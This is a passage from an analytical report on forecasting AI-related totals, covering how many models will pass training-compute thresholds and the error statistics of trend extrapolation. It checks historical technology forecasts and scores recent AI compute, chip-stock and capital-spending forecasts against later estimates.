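A law could instead cover every new model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest run to date. If that factor is ten, Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The range is 6 to 8 for a factor of about three and 20 to 24 for a factor of about 32.

These numbers are stable because they don't depend on the growth rate. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2.3 / s, depends only on the largest run's share of training compute, but that share can vary a lot from year to year. The observed numbers were 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023, so an office that planned for 15 models might face twice as many in one year as in another. The forecast's 90% intervals for single years run from as low as 6 to as high as 35.

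A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it can let increasingly capable models through because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Even at the low end, a run in 2028 could match the ability of one that used ten times as much compute in 2024. Regulators have a reason to keep the threshold fixed and accept a growing count if the danger comes from what a model can do. A moving threshold makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from models being ahead of what society has had time to adapt to, but it requires someone to know how large the largest run is.

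### Epoch AI's forecast

In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest training run from investment in the largest computing cluster, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many models will exceed a threshold from the number of notable models released each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of training-run sizes.

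In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. The other two scenarios vary investment and the two model counts.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
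| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, close to Epoch AI's 30. A year later the forecasts are further apart, at 47 and about 80. Epoch AI expects faster growth in the largest training run and more model releases each year. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement for 2026 only modestly supports either one.

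### One history, three trends

The second row of the table depends largely on which curve is fitted to the data. From 2010 to 2024, the number of notable models with known training compute grew by about 18% a year. Extending that rate gives 162 new models in 2030. A straight line through the same data adds three or four models a year and gives 68. The two curves are close in 2025, when the exponential gives 61 and the line about 50, but by 2030 the exponential gives 2.4 times as many models as the line.

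The data don't clearly favour either curve. Epoch AI compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The straight line scored slightly better for 2010–2024, but the exponential scored better when the data started in 2000. Epoch AI chose the exponential for its median partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

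The third figure, 310, depends on why the recorded number of models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. If the fall only reflects a delay in recording models, the growth rate before 2021, 25% a year, is the better guide. Delays do happen, because a paper can take years to collect the 1,000 citations that make a model notable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* page lists 59 and 35 for the same year, presumably because it includes models identified later.

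### Checking the scenarios against electricity

Epoch AI's inputs cover only the largest cluster, so Epoch checked whether the world could power all the projected runs together. It added up the compute of every model in a year, calculated how many of the best chips could do that much arithmetic if they ran all year, and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws. In the median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run.

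The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios implied unreasonably high power demand for 2030, so Epoch AI assumed a cheaper largest cluster in both. The aggressive scenario's cluster now costs $1 trillion, half the original figure, and the median scenario's costs $200 billion, down from about $300 billion. The median scenario now needs around 50 GW for training, about half of what Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centers to have in 2030. The aggressive scenario, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely, needs 700 GW. That matches the highest demand forecast Epoch AI found and leaves almost no power for running the models.

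Cutting investment by a third lowers the largest run by only 0.18 orders of magnitude, so it affects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP much less than the electricity bill. The growth rate is still open to question, though. Epoch AI puts the cost of the largest cluster at about $3 billion at the start of 2025, so reaching $200 billion five years later requires spending to grow 2.3 times a year, below the historical rate of three times. With hardware performance per dollar growing 1.3 times and runs getting 13% longer each year, the largest run would grow about 3.4 times a year on average instead of 4.6.

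Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of the model on past data. With data up to 2022, its forecasts of how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024 were off by an average of five. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of five is tolerable for a total in the hundreds, but only about 20 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

### The count so far

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the first model above 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4, to March 2023, and reports more than 30 by June 2025. In the itemised list of 33 models from mid-2025, only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI inferred that figure from test scores, a method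 that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure may well be above 10^26.

Grok 4, a later release, brings the number of models with published estimates above 10^26 FLOP to at least three. Epoch AI's median forecast for the start of 2027 was about 30, and its conservative forecast was 10. Taken at face value, the forecast was far too high.

But fewer and fewer runs can be counted. Eight of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, dataset size or length of training for several of their largest systems. Outsiders use these numbers to calculate training compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute.

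Developers could easily have passed the threshold many times without publishing the figures. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100s can do 10^26 16-bit operations in 100 days. Such a run would have occupied less than 2% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

There is also some evidence that growth in the largest runs really did slow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were getting too little return from ever larger training runs, and a widespread view that GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. If the largest run had grown by a factor of 4.6 a year since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A pause in the growth of the largest runs would reduce the number of models above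 10^27 FLOP much more than the number above 10^26, because other developers can still catch up with a run that xAI completed in early 2025.

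## How large are the errors when other technologies are forecast this way?

Most AI forecasts are too recent to show how wrong a projection can be after ten or twenty years, but records for other technologies go back much further. Farmer and Lafond used those records to derive a formula for the size of the error, then tested it on thousands of forecasts of technology costs.

### A trend with random shocks

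In their model, the logarithm of a quantity changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

ln N(t) = ln N(t − 1) + μ + shock

Without the shocks, this is ordinary compounding, and the drift μ is the logarithm of the growth factor. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, which measures the size of a typical shock. If K is 0.3, a typical shock multiplies or divides that year's growth factor by about 1.35.

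The shocks are permanent, so if a quantity jumps in one year, the next year's growth starts from the higher level. A forecaster who fits a straight line to a logarithmic chart instead assumes that later values will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that treating shocks as permanent gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from the latest value for τ years. The values in between cancel out of the average, so the estimated trend depends only on the first and last values in the window. The variance of the forecast's log error is approximately

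K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τ × K². This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend.

The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. The trend is estimated by averaging m yearly changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. The same error is added in every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as there are yearly changes in the data.

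In an invented example with m = 4, K = 0.3 and τ = 3, the variance is 0.09 × (3 + 9/4), or 0.47, and the standard deviation is 0.69. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the median in natural logs, which is a factor of e^1.35, or 3.9. If the median forecast is 100 million, the range runs from 26 million to 385 million.

These values are close to those available to forecasters of AI chips. The three yearly growth factors of Nvidia's sales between 2022 and 2025 give a K of about 0.34, though three observations are too few to estimate it precisely. Uncertainty about K widens the range further. If the forecaster in the example had to estimate K from the same four changes, the proper distribution would be Student's t, which has fatter tails, and the 95% range would run from about one-ninth of the median to nine times the median.

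### Why the mean is higher than the median

A range that is symmetrical in logarithms is lopsided in ordinary numbers. If the central value is 100 million and the total is equally likely to be half or double that, the average is 125 million, because doubling adds 100 million while halving subtracts only 50 million.

When log errors follow a normal distribution with variance v, the mean is e^(v/2) times the median. In the example v is 0.47, so the forecast's mean is 127 million, 27% above its median. Its mode, the single most likely value, is e^(−v) times the median, or about 62 million.

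The gap between the mean and the median widens quickly because the variance grows with the square of the horizon. After ten years, with the same m and K, the mean would be almost five times the median.

Forecasters therefore have to state whether they are giving a median or a mean. The median shows whether a total is more likely than not to exceed some value. The mean suits someone who needs to add forecasts together, such as a planner combining expected demand from several regions, because the means sum to the mean of the total, which is generally not true of medians. Farmer and Lafond report medians, partly because calculating a median doesn't require an estimate of the variance. When a forecast uses their Student's t distribution, its mean is infinite.

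### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with *hindcasts*, which are forecasts of already known values made using only earlier data. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, plastics, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they used six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year on record. They then moved the six-year window forward and repeated this. The test produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

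The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts. The table below applies the formula to a window of five yearly changes. Its last column uses K = 0.15, their estimate for solar modules, and treats K as known.

| Years ahead | Variance, as a multiple of K² | Share of variance from misestimated trend | 95% range, factor either side of median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 17% | 1.4 |
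| 5 | 10 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 67% | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 80% | 19 |

The formula correctly predicted how the errors grew, but actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With a carry-over parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors matched those in the hindcasts at nearly every horizon, and the errors had the expected distribution. In the invented example, the same parameter would widen the 95% range from a factor of 3.9 to a factor of 5.2 on either side of the median.

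The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because they chose the carry-over value of 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost records, the average was only 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. But a single parameter fitted to more than 6,000 forecasts is unlikely to match the errors at 20 horizons by luck.

The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. The test leaves out 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly fall over the whole record, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones those would be.

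Forecasts improved as the window lengthened, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window Farmer and Lafond could test properly. In the invented example, using 16 changes instead of four would narrow the 95% range from 3.9 to 3.0. This is an argument against discarding early years without a specific reason. A forecaster of chip sales has such a reason for leaving out 2023, but doing so makes the trend much less certain.

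Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies puts K at about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. The cost of milk fell 2% a year, with a K of 0.02. The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24, and that of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with a K of 0.83. Anyone forecasting something that grows as fast as AI compute should therefore expect large shocks, even if the last few years were smooth.

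The method can still support useful conclusions. Solar module prices fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. Using those 33 yearly price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Does knowing the cause help?

An *experience curve* links cost to production instead of time. It assumes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles, for example because manufacturers learn from making more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with hindcasts for 51 products and technologies.

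The experience curve did about as well as a simple time trend. In most of the records, cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate, so the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs also fall by 20% every two years, and we can't tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. When production grows at a constant rate, the error formula for the experience curve reduces exactly to K²(τ + τ²/m).

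The test also gave the experience curve an advantage, because Lafond and colleagues used actual future production as its input. A real-time forecaster would have to predict production first. The experience curve is more useful for policy questions, such as how much cheaper solar modules would become if governments bought more of them, provided that production actually causes the fall in cost.

### Costs are not quantities

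Both studies tested forecasts of unit costs, and neither shows that the same formula works for quantities like the number of chips, agents or models. Quantities can run into limits such as the number of possible users, and a new use can make them surge.

Internet traffic is an example of such a surge. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) collects traffic figures for the main long-distance links in the United States, known as backbones. The figures up to 1994 are precise measurements from the government-funded backbone, and the later ones are estimates. The growth factors are calculated from these figures, using the midpoint of each range.

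| December | Terabytes a month | Growth factor a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1 |

From 1990 to 1994, traffic doubled every year with hardly any variation, and K was only about 0.07. Applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to those years gives a median forecast of 66 terabytes for December 1996. Even with the fatter tails of Student's t, the 95% range is only 46 to 94 terabytes. Actual traffic was about 1,500 terabytes, 23 times the median. The web had reached the general public, and growth from 1990 to 1994 had varied too little for the formula to allow for a jump that large.

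### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

The surge of 1995 and 1996 then led people to the opposite mistake. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy* by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. Its introduction states as a fact that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". A later chapter attributes the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies.

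Doubling every 100 days means growing 12.5-fold a year. At that rate, internet traffic would have grown from its December 1997 level to roughly 5 to 8 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that actual traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. Using the middle of each range, the projection was about 230 times too high after three years, even though its starting number was roughly right.

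One of the rate's two flaws was that it reflected a period that was already over. Coffman and Odlyzko had pointed out in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 together, but only about doubled in 1997.

The press and the public also applied the rate to the wrong quantity, traffic on the whole internet. Odlyzko (2010) told a mailing list of network engineers that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, at a time when the company was gaining market share. He found a record of a conference where a questioner asked a UUNET executive about traffic, the executive answered about capacity, and neither seemed to notice the difference.

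Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that capacity on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States grew by 165% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while traffic grew by 88% a year. Over that period, capacity grew about 100-fold and traffic 20-fold, so a forecaster who used one rate for the other would have been wrong by a factor of about five.

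Simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim was false. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That is about 5 million bits a second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users, most of whom had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second.

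Many engineers knew the story was wrong but didn't say so, according to Odlyzko's summary of their replies. Some didn't want to criticise colleagues in public, and others found the story useful for getting budgets approved. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year while the company's own researchers were publishing evidence that it doubled. Telecommunications companies built far more capacity than anyone needed, and the sector crashed in 2000.

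### When the better estimate also fails

Coffman and Odlyzko thought there were reasonable arguments that internet traffic would keep doubling each year until 2010. That would have meant a thousandfold increase, to between 20 and 36 million terabytes a month. Later figures from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, reproduced in *Internet traffic*, put the 2010 total at 2.6 to 3.1 million, about a tenth of the projection. Traffic doubled in 2001 and 2002, but over the decade it grew by an average of only about 59% a year.

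The researchers had used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70% and 150% a year. Even at 70%, the forecast for 2010 would have been nearly twice the actual total. They were careful, had the best data available, and used a rate that had held in most years since 1990, but a moderate error in that rate compounded over ten years.

In 2003, IDC, the research firm that now forecasts billions of AI agents, expected world internet traffic to rise from 180 petabits a day in 2002 to 5,175 by the end of 2007 (Haley, 2003, *Traffic Jam Could Lift Telecom*). The monthly totals in Cisco's *The History and Future of Internet Traffic* convert to about 94 petabits a day in 2002 and 1,180 in 2007.

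The forecast was 4.4 times too high by Cisco's figures. IDC's starting number was 1.9 times Cisco's, and its higher growth rate (96% a year, compared with Cisco's 66%) accounted for the other factor of 2.3. IDC and Cisco may have counted traffic differently, so part of the gap in the starting numbers may not be an error.

### Fifty billion connected devices

In 2010 the chief executive of Ericsson, a telecommunications equipment maker, predicted that 50 billion devices would be connected by 2020. A 2011 Cisco paper by Dave Evans repeated the number and gave a figure of 12.5 billion for 2010. Together, the two figures imply modest growth of about 15% a year.

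Cisco later counted 18.4 billion networked devices in 2018 and expected 29.3 billion in 2023. Steady growth between those figures gives about 22 billion in 2020, so the forecast for 2020 was too high by a factor of about 2.3.

Most of the error may have come from the starting figure. Cisco's own internet traffic forecasters, also writing in 2011, put the number of networked devices in 2010 at about one per person, or roughly 7 billion. If they were counting the same things, Evans's starting figure was too high by a factor of 1.8, which accounts for about 70% of the log error. Growth from 7 billion to 22 billion is about 12% a year, not far below the 15% he assumed. Better research on growth rates would hardly have helped this forecast, whereas the growth rate was what mattered for internet traffic.

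### Solar power that kept growing

The International Energy Agency made the opposite error with solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, fourteen years early.

The projection amounted to an average of 10.5 GW of new panels a year, not much more than buyers were already installing. Later editions of the agency's annual outlook also projected that yearly additions would stay close to the latest level or rise slowly. Additions actually rose much faster, and total capacity grew by about 40% a year from 2009 to 2016.

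The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on government policies, not as predictions, and some governments did more for solar power than the scenarios assumed. But modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year for three decades, so it was reasonable to expect that prices would keep falling and attract more buyers.

An exponential forecast would have been closer, though still too high. Growth of 40% a year from 2009 would have produced about 3,600 GW by the end of 2024, less than twice the actual total of roughly 2,000 GW. A straight line to the agency's figure for 2030 gives about 180 GW for the same date, roughly one-eleventh of the actual total.

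### Neither line is the safe choice

The table compares the projections in these cases. The factors are calculated from the figures above.

| Projection | Period | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet traffic doubles every 100 days | 1997–2000 | 230 times too high | Rate from a surge, and for another quantity |
| US internet traffic doubles every year | 2000–2010 | 10 times too high | Growth slowed |
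| IDC's world internet traffic | 2002–2007 | 4.4 times too high | Base and rate |
| Connected devices | 2010–2020 | 2.3 times too high | Base |
| Solar capacity, steady additions | 2009–2024 | 11 times too low | Additions kept growing |

The internet cases alone might suggest always assuming that growth will slow, but that assumption would have led to the solar error. The telecommunications industry had made a similar mistake before the boom. Data traffic was growing quickly in the early 1990s, but it was such a small part of the total that overall demand still followed slow-growing telephone calls, and the industry repeatedly underestimated how much bandwidth customers wanted.

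Forecasts that assume growth will slow are sometimes right. Coffman and Odlyzko report that the number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, to more than 150,000. If that rate had continued, there would have been 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters around 1970 expected growth to drop to between 25% and 30% a year, and it seems to have done so.

Growth slowed for modems but continued for solar panels, and a forecaster could not have predicted either outcome from the early part of the curve. Evidence from outside the curve was more useful. Modem speeds ruled out the claimed internet traffic, a second count cast doubt on the figure of 12.5 billion devices, and thirty years of falling prices gave buyers a reason to install more solar panels each year.

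## How have forecasts of AI totals turned out?

Farmer and Lafond could score thousands of cost forecasts by one rule because they had produced them all with the same method. Forecasts of AI totals are few, and they differ in their units, dates and definitions. So an evaluator has to make several choices before calculating any error, and those choices can change whether a forecast is judged accurate.

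### Scoring a forecast

Ideally, the forecaster names the definition and the data source in advance. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) summarises a tournament on its forecasting website that included a question about total annual investment in AI companies, in 2021 dollars. The public's median forecast for 2025 was $489 billion. By Stanford HAI's count, private investment that year was about $345 billion, and total corporate investment, which includes acquisitions, was about $582 billion. Prices rose about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so these amounts come to $290 billion and $490 billion in 2021 dollars. The forecast was therefore about 1.7 times the figure for private investment and almost equal to the figure for total corporate investment.

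Once the definition is settled, the evaluator can calculate the log error, which is −0.11 for a forecast 10% too low. To assess several forecasts, the evaluator needs two averages of their log errors. The ordinary average shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and the average of the absolute values shows how far off they usually are. If one forecast is double the outcome and another is half the outcome, the ordinary average is zero, although both were badly wrong.

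An evaluator who knows the starting number should also split the log error into the part from the error in the starting number and the part from the error in the growth rate, since both can be large even when their sum is small.

A small error is also unimpressive if anyone could have matched it by continuing the trend. The evaluator should therefore apply the last known growth factor to the last known total, using only data available when the forecast was made, and score the result in the same way. A detailed model adds something only if its error is smaller than the error of this simple extrapolation.

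### When the data change afterwards

The total number of AI chips is itself an estimate, so whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on when it is checked. AI 2027 forecast a stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at more than 15 million, which would have made the forecast up to 20% too high. But the January data left out most of Nvidia's last quarter, and in May Epoch AI's estimate was about 20 million, which made the forecast about 10% too low.

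Revisions can also affect one unit much more than another. In one revision, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. A forecast that had matched both earlier estimates exactly would now be 26% too low for capacity but only about 5% too low for the number of chips.

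The simplest remedy is to state beforehand which edition of the data will count, such as the first one published six months after the forecast date. An evaluator can then repeat the calculation with the latest edition and report both results. A revision that raises every year's figure by the same proportion changes the base error but not the rate error. The TPU revision probably changed both, because it assigned earlier dates to Google's switch to newer chips.

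### AI 2027's compute path

AI 2027 gives the stock of AI chips for each year, and the table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold. The mid-2026 forecast is interpolated between two year-end figures. Epoch AI's value for the end of 2024 is calculated from its finding that the stock tripled in 2025, and the value for the end of 2026 extends its sales trend.

| Date | AI 2027, million H100e | Epoch AI, million H100e | Forecast divided by estimate |
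|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.27 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Mid-2026 | 27 | 31–33 | 0.81–0.87 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | about 49 | 0.82 |

The forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low because its starting number, which was 27% too high, partly offset its growth factor, which was 2.1 instead of 3.0. In logarithms, a base error of +0.24 and a rate error of −0.35 add up to −0.11. If Dean had started from 6.7 million and kept his growth rate, he would have forecast 14 million and been 29% too low. AI 2027 also gives 10 million for March 2025, when Epoch AI's figures imply about 9 million. Measuring from March makes both errors smaller, but growth was still faster than Dean expected, and his high base still offset part of the shortfall.

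By 2026 the high base no longer made up for the slow growth. The year isn't over, but the forecast of 40 million already looks too low. Buyers acquired at least 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, and the stock would end the year at 40 million only if they bought at most 9 million in the second half. Sales would have to fall, but Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter.

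The two sources define an H100e slightly differently. AI 2027 multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, and counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI says that switching to this kind of measure usually makes little difference. Counting chips that are running instead of chips sold makes a bigger difference. The forecast was 13% too high if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and 50% too high if only 12 million were. Sales are the fairer comparison, because AI 2027 adds up chips produced, even though it calls the total "available" compute.

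Simply extending the trend would have been about as accurate. AI 2027 estimates that the stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million H100e during 2024. Repeating that growth rate gives 18 million for 2025 and 38 million for 2026, almost the same as the forecast. Dean's work on packaging and memory therefore hasn't yet improved on extending the trend, though it could after 2027, when he expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth.

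*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, gives each prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the pace is the logarithm of actual growth divided by the logarithm of predicted growth. The quantitative predictions as a group scored about 0.65.

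That average depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and the authors found compute growth mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 0.75 and the median to 0.84. They prefer to average by category because they think what AI systems can do is more central to tracking AI progress than compute is. Epoch AI's figures would give the chip stock a pace of about 1.5 for 2025 (ln 3 / ln 2.12), well above the scenario. A score based only on growth leaves out the high base that brought the forecast total so close to the estimate.

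The paper names the largest training run as a possible exception to compute being on pace. Its best guess is that no run had exceeded OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but it calls the uncertainty "extremely wide". Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. The paper's guess would require GPT-4.5 to have used at least eight times as much compute as Epoch AI listed, so even the starting number for this forecast is in doubt.

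AI 2027 forecast that the leading AI company's annual revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. The scenario's forecast for 2026 is $55 billion. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion.

### Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the training compute of leading models would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew from there at Aschenbrenner's rate, it would reach about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and 1.2 × 10^27 in September 2026.

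In 2025, whether the forecast looked too low or too high depended on which company's model an evaluator chose. Grok-3, the largest run, was released in February and used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 2.4 times the forecast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May, has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half of what the forecast growth rate implies for that month.

The known record has barely risen since. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, so the forecast for that month was 2.4 times too high. The same growth rate had given a forecast that was too low by the same factor 19 months earlier.

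Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives almost exactly Grok-3's compute in February 2025, but it gives 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, 12 times the known record. Grok-3 was probably in the data used to calculate the rate, so the match isn't a successful forecast. The later miss shows how quickly the steeper trend overshoots if the largest runs stop growing.

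Training runs may not have stopped growing. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would take up roughly a fifth of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity for 100 days. If any developer has secretly completed a run of that size, Aschenbrenner's forecast was right.

His hardware forecasts are easier to check, because outsiders can see data centers. He expected the largest training cluster in 2026 to have about a million H100e and draw 1 GW. Epoch AI's trends summary lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known data center, with roughly 700,000 H100e and 1.1 GW. By November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest, and xAI had been aiming for about 1.4 million H100e there. His forecast of a million H100e looks close, although a single training run may use only part of a site.

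Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment was much too low. He expected about $500 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. Companies can buy far more chips than one training run needs, so total spending went well past his forecast even though the largest known training run was behind the growth he predicted.

### Capital spending and the analysts

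In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it kept growing 70% a year. The companies define capital spending differently, so Epoch AI built a consistent measure from their financial filings by adding new finance leases to cash spending. In the first check of the forecast, Stewart reported in June that the five companies had spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected.

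Epoch AI's projection was off by less than 1%, which is impressive, but one quarter is too short to test a growth rate. The companies' spending rose from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter to $156.1 billion, which equals growth of about 52% a year. Growth of 70% a year from $140.6 billion would have given about $160 billion. The projection was closer because its fitted line was below the actual figure for the previous quarter.

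Epoch AI's forecast for the whole year is a better test, and it also looks accurate so far. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) reported in August that hyperscalers had spent $330 billion in the first half and that analysts expected another $469 billion in the second, which would make $799 billion for the year. Vanguard puts the total at $777 billion. Epoch AI's projection is 1% to 4% below these totals.

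Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that analysts' consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. The table applies the 20% to Vanguard's series, which may not cover exactly the same companies. For 2026, it uses the consensus that Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025. The third column repeats the previous year's growth.

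| Year | Consensus, $ billion | Previous growth repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 185 | 149 | 241 |
| 2025 | 289 | 377 | 416 |
| 2026 | 527 | 718 | 777, partly estimated |

Analysts' consensus forecast of capex was 23% too low for 2024, 30% too low for 2025 and, on present figures, 32% too low for 2026. Companies report the previous year's spending in their accounts, so nearly all of this error comes from the growth rate. A forecast that repeated the previous year's growth rate would have been within 10% in 2025 and 2026. It would have done worse than the analysts in 2024, because capex fell slightly in 2023 and then surged.

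The analysts kept expecting spending growth to slow. In the third quarter of 2025 spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, and they expected growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. Based on earlier investment booms, Goldman Sachs thought the consensus forecast might be as much as $200 billion too low, but even adding that amount gives a total of only $727 billion.

Consensus forecasts also change so fast that a score for one means little without the forecast's date. Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza* (2025) gives an August 2025 consensus of $402 billion for four companies in 2026, only 15% more than their expected spending for 2025. By August 2026, according to Barron's, analysts had raised their estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with 33% for a typical revision over the past decade. Their estimates for Alphabet rose from $82 billion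 to $301 billion.

### ChatGPT's messages and users

The 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workers includes a short forecast of ChatGPT messages. Epoch AI assumed that messages kept growing at a rate of 5.8 times a year from June to September 2025, which gave about 4 billion a day.

Scoring this forecast would require a September count from OpenAI that used the same method as its June count. But even a large change in growth would have produced a modest error. If annual growth had dropped from 5.8-fold to 2.4-fold in June, users would have sent 3.3 billion messages a day in September, and the forecast would have been 25% too high. That error is tiny compared with the 750-fold range of the digital-worker estimate that used the forecast.

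OpenAI's own planning shows a different kind of miss. The company reportedly reached one billion weekly ChatGPT users about seven months later than it had planned. To compare a late date with a wrong total, an evaluator can convert it:

log error = delay in years × ln r

where r is the growth factor during the delay. If users were doubling every year, a seven-month delay means that the plan was 50% too high on the target date. At growth of 25% a year, it was only 14% too high. The faster something grows, the more serious a given delay is.

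### Forecasting panels

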